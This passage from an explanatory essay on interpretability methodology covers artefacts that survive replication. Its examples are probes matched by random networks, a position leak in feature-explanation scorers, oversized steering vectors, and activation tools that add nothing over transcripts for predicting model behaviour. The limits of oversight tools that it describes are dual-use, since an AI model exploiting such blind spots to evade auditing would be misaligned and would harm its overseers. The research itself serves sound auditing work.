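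Both failures came at least partly from the same flaw in the probe, which compared the activations with fixed vectors for the names, taken out of context. When Sion went back to the development data, the probe could not reliably identify even points whose names were printed in the prompt. New questions could not reveal this flaw because it affected every set equally, so the two failures do not establish that the model holds no information about the other route.

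Sion replaced the fixed vectors with activations recorded as the model processed each name, and the probe's score rose to about 69% of pairs. This success was no easier to interpret, because each problem had only two points at the relevant depth, and a probe could identify the one on the chosen route and pick the other. A control that did exactly this scored 82%.

For the last stage, Sion designed pairs of problems in which this shortcut could not work. As a positive control, the probe had to identify a point on the chosen route from twelve candidates at least 80% of the time. It scored only 40% at first, so Sion treated the null result for the unchosen route as inconclusive. With more training problems and a different layer, it reached 89%. It then scored 52.1% (interval 48.0 to 55.7) on the unchosen route, where guessing gives 50%.

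This null result is more informative than the first, although a probe that can read the chosen route may still miss a fainter trace of the other route. The result is also exploratory, because Sion did not run another sealed test. If the true advantage over guessing was about 2 points, as the data suggested, a test with 600 new families would have had only a 35% chance of detecting it.

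## Errors that persist on new questions

Suppose the invented steering vector does nothing for truthfulness but makes the model's answers longer, and the scorer gives long answers 10 points too many. The result of any run is then

measured gain = true gain + bias + luck of the questions

New questions change only the sampling error, so a bias in the method remains. With a true gain of zero and a bias of 10 points, a run with 50 questions would find a significant gain 42% of the time, a run with 200 questions 94% of the time, and a run with 800 almost always. A vector with a true gain of 10 points and no bias would produce the same figures. An artefact, meaning a result that comes from the method of measurement, can therefore replicate as well as a real effect, and a larger follow-up makes it look more convincing. In the earlier calculation, shared errors of this kind made a team's own successes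 weaker evidence.

The team can also be wrong about why a real gain occurs. The score could rise again on new questions even if the vector doesn't strengthen the model's own representation of truth. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists four ways an explanation can go wrong. The estimate may be unstable, even the best explanation of the chosen kind may fit poorly, several incompatible explanations may fit equally well, or the researchers may have measured something other than what they claim. New questions mainly help with unstable estimates. If two explanations predict the same gain on every question of a certain kind, testing more questions of that kind can't show which is right.

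### A probe that works on an untrained network

The paper's title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found spots that seemed to respond to the photographs, because the researchers tested so many places without correcting for the number of tests. A second scan would probably have exposed the mistake, since random noise would have produced different spots.

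*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also describes a more persistent error. The researchers trained probes to tell positive from negative film reviews using the activations of BERT, an older language model. On 1,000 sentences, probes at every layer did much better than guessing. The researchers then replaced BERT's weights with random ones, which erases everything the model has learned, and trained new probes, repeating this 100 times. They could not statistically distinguish the trained model from the random ones at any layer.

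An untrained network still turns different words into different numbers. A probe can learn from these numbers that "awful" tends to appear in negative reviews, and researchers might credit the model with what the probe learned. New reviews contain many of the same words, so the probe would succeed on them too.

To test a probe against B random networks, the researchers count how many of them match or beat the trained model and calculate

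p = (1 + that number) / (B + 1)

For p to stay below 0.05, at most four of 100 random networks may match the trained model. Twenty networks are enough if the trained model beats them all. Shuffling the labels takes less compute, but it only tests whether the activations carry any information about sentiment, and an untrained network could also pass that test.

BERT's middle layers passed the random-network test when the probes identified parts of speech instead of sentiment, doing significantly better than the random networks. A failed test doesn't show that the information is missing. People can still say that sentiment is readable from BERT's activations, but this experiment provides no good evidence that BERT learned to represent it.

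A team that published the sentiment result without this control could catch the error in a follow-up by adding twenty randomised copies of the model, even without new reviews. An outside team that ran the same code on new reviews would miss the error, because the code compares the probe only with guessing.

### A scorer that rewards a shortcut

Researchers often ask a language model to explain what a sparse autoencoder feature responds to, then ask another model to score the explanation. In one common test, called fuzzing, the scorer reads the explanation and short texts with some tokens marked, then judges whether those tokens fit the explanation.

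*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) shows that answering "yes" whenever a text's middle token is marked can do very well on this test without the explanation. Chen used results stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features. For GPT-2 small, the stored texts in which a feature is active are mostly 17 tokens long, with the strongest activation in the middle. The middle token is therefore nearly always marked in these texts, and almost never marked in the texts where the feature is inactive.

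After finding this shortcut on 50 features, Chen preregistered a test on 500 further GPT-2 features and some from Gemma 2 2B. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on active texts and the accuracy on inactive texts. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Features | Middle-token rule | Rule that only counts marks | Language-model scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 50 from GPT-2 | 0.985 | 0.956 | 0.790 to 0.858 |
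| 500 further from GPT-2 | 0.979 | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| 12 from Gemma | 0.552 | 0.981 | 0.794 |

The registered verdict was "leak replicates" for GPT-2 and "no position leak" for Gemma. The Gemma texts are longer, and the strongest activation can be anywhere in them. But the inactive texts have about twice as many marks as the active ones, so counting the marks reveals the answer.

Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them with the code that probably produced them. If the marks on inactive texts had fallen at random positions, the middle-token rule would have scored 0.880 on the 500 features, which is not clearly better than the language models. The counting rule does not depend on where those marks fell.

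A scorer may also ignore an available shortcut. For each of three scorers, Chen found 16 texts in which the middle token pointed to the wrong answer. Each scorer accepted 9 or 10 of the 11 active texts and rejected all 5 inactive ones, so there is no sign that they followed the middle token. A preregistered test with another scorer, the commercial model Jev, did not show that the shortcut changes how features rank, but it covered only 49 features and could have missed a modest change. The rankings may well be sound, but a high score on these texts is poor evidence that an explanation is good.

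Chen recommends reporting every score beside the score of the best rule that ignores the explanation. Researchers can also cut the texts at random positions and give the scorer explanations that belong to other features. Chen tried this on a related task, in which the scorer predicts how active a feature is on each token. On the stored texts, Jev's predictions had a correlation of 0.478 with the real activations, while always picking the middle token scored about 0.72. On texts cut at random positions, Jev scored 0.331 with the right explanations and 0.013 with the wrong ones, while always picking the best fixed position scored 0.015. These controls showed that a rule based only on position could score well on the stored texts, and that Jev does use the explanations.

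The original team could add these rules to a follow-up with little extra work, since they don't require running a model. Without them, the original team or an outside team using the same software would probably find similar scores on new features, because the software would cut and mark the new texts in the same way. Newer software might not help. The current version of delphi, a tool related to the one behind Neuronpedia's stored results, no longer centres the texts by default, but it marks the same position in every inactive text, and a rule based on that position scores 0.978.

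The shortcut in Jacopin's rhyme scorer, which could credit lines for containing the injected word, would also have survived a change of poems.

### A vector that works by another route

A steering vector that makes a model translate into Spanish may not recreate the model's internal state when it translates normally. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested whether steering recreates the normal internal state in two models. Llama-3.1-8B translated English words into Spanish, and Qwen2.5-7B put present-tense verbs into the past.

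Each prompt gave ten worked examples followed by a new word. In the shuffled version, the researchers paired the ten answers with the wrong examples, so the prompt no longer demonstrated the task. They made a steering vector from correct prompts and added it while the model processed shuffled ones.

If the vector recreates the natural state at that layer, copying the activation from the correct prompt into the shuffled one should also work, and the vector should still work when scaled down to the size of the natural difference between the two prompts. The researchers tested both changes on 64 new prompts per model. As a reference, they copied the natural activation at the chosen layer and every later one, which produced the right answer every time. The table shows how much each change raised the model's preference for the right answer, as a share of the increase from that reference.

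| Change on the shuffled prompt | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Natural activation at the chosen layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Steering vector at full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Steering vector at natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Another task's vector, same size as the full-strength one | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random vector, same size as the full-strength one | 0.175 | −0.316 |

The full-strength vector worked on the new prompts, but the explanation failed both tests. The vector was 77 times as large as the typical natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as large in Llama. In Qwen, a vector for a different task worked about as well, so the effect was not specific to the past tense. In Llama, no other vector the researchers tried came close, but this doesn't show that the past-tense vector recreates a natural state.

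Shih and colleagues also describe an edit that does change the state a model computes from. They trained a model to track its position in a puzzle, then changed its internal record of the position but not the text. The model applied the next move to the changed position 80% of the time in one version of the puzzle and 91% in another, compared with about 2% after control edits. When they changed the next move, the result changed to match. A vector that only pushed the model towards a particular answer would not have this effect.

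The steering experiment covered only one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there, and the researchers changed activations only at the last token of the prompt. The model's natural representation of the task may span several tokens or layers, in which case copying one activation would not be enough. The experiment shows that the vector does not recreate the natural activation at that token and layer, but it does not show what the vector does instead.

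A team that already has the vector and both kinds of prompt needs only a few more runs for these controls. An outside team that only ran the original steering code on new prompts would find that steering works and might become more confident in the wrong explanation.

### A tool that adds nothing to the transcript

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether interpretability tools help an AI agent predict a model's behaviour. They built CHIVE, a system that looks for odd behaviour in a model's responses and edits the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range for a function with the parameters "max" and "min" while explaining some code. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after CHIVE renamed the parameters "a" and "b".

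The agent, Claude Opus 4.8, read a transcript and estimated the probability that a given edit would change the behaviour. In some runs, it could also use one of three tools that interpret the model's activations. The researchers measured how often the agent gave a higher probability to an edit that changed the behaviour than to one that did not. Guessing would score 0.5 on this measure.

| What the agent could use | Score on 1,294 claims |
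|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 |
| Transcript and activation oracle, a model that answers questions about activations | 0.810 |
| Transcript and natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in words | 0.808 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 |

Without the first row, the score of 0.81 would have looked like a success for all three tools, and would probably have recurred on another thousand claims. The tools also failed to help when GPT-5.5 or Gemini-3.1-Pro made the predictions, or when the researchers studied a second model, Qwen3-8B. With Gemini, two of the tools made the predictions worse.

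The tools often described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but the agent could usually see both in the transcript. The tools rarely connected the two. The natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

Karvonen and colleagues also looked at four published cases in which researchers had used this autoencoder to find out why a model behaved strangely. They gave two older Claude models only a description of the behaviour and asked each for five possible causes. In every case, each model named the published cause among its first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The autoencoder may have been useful for confirming the cause, but these cases are weak evidence that researchers needed it to think of the cause.

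The researchers had little reason to want this result, since all four had helped develop activation oracles and three had worked on the natural-language autoencoder. One of them, Subhash Kantamneni, had also co-written the earlier work in which the apparent advantage of sparse probes disappeared when they were compared with stronger standard methods.

The researchers also note that anyone who can run the model can try the edit, so the task is only a stand-in for cases where no such check exists. The agent could read activations but not change them, which excludes steering, and the researchers did not test tools that analyse a model's weights or circuits. Some edits may be impossible to predict without trying them, so nobody knows how high a score a better tool could reach. Similar tools have helped agents find behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into a model, perhaps because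 such behaviours leave traces of concepts that do not appear in the prompt.

In a summary on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Karvonen and colleagues add that most of the behaviours they studied were simpler than those Anthropic investigates before releasing a model. They conclude that their results neither validate nor invalidate the tools for such investigations. They acknowledge that most of Anthropic's published case studies lack a comparison with somebody who reads only the transcript.

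A team that had tested only agents with tools could run the same agent without tools as a baseline in a follow-up. An outside team would overlook the missing baseline if it reused code that always gave the agent a tool.

### What fresh questions do to each kind of claim

A team could run all four kinds of control on its original questions, because none of the errors depends on a lucky choice of questions. Repeating the controls on new questions is still worthwhile, because the control results can also be due to luck or tuning.

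The table shows what a follow-up can add if it changes only the questions and is large enough to give a clear result. The examples come from the invented steering study.

| Claim | Success on fresh questions | Failure on fresh questions |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on these questions: the score rose by 12 points on the original 50 | Makes luck or tuning a less likely cause of the rise | Leaves the measured rise unchanged, but makes luck or tuning a more likely cause |
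| Effect size: the average gain is about 12 points | Supports the figure only if the new gain is also close to 12 | Suggests a smaller gain, even if the vector has some effect |
| Generality over questions: the vector works on short factual questions | Supports the claim for questions like the new ones | Counts directly against the claim |
| Generality over models: such vectors work in other models too | Says almost nothing about other models | Weakens the example behind the claim, but doesn't test other models |
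| Mechanism: the vector strengthens the model's own representation of truth | Shows that there is still a gain to explain, but doesn't rule out other explanations | Removes some or all of the gain that the mechanism was supposed to explain |
| Practical usefulness: the vector is worth using | Supports the claim only if the vector beats simpler methods, such as adding a sentence to the prompt | Is a good reason not to use the vector on such questions |
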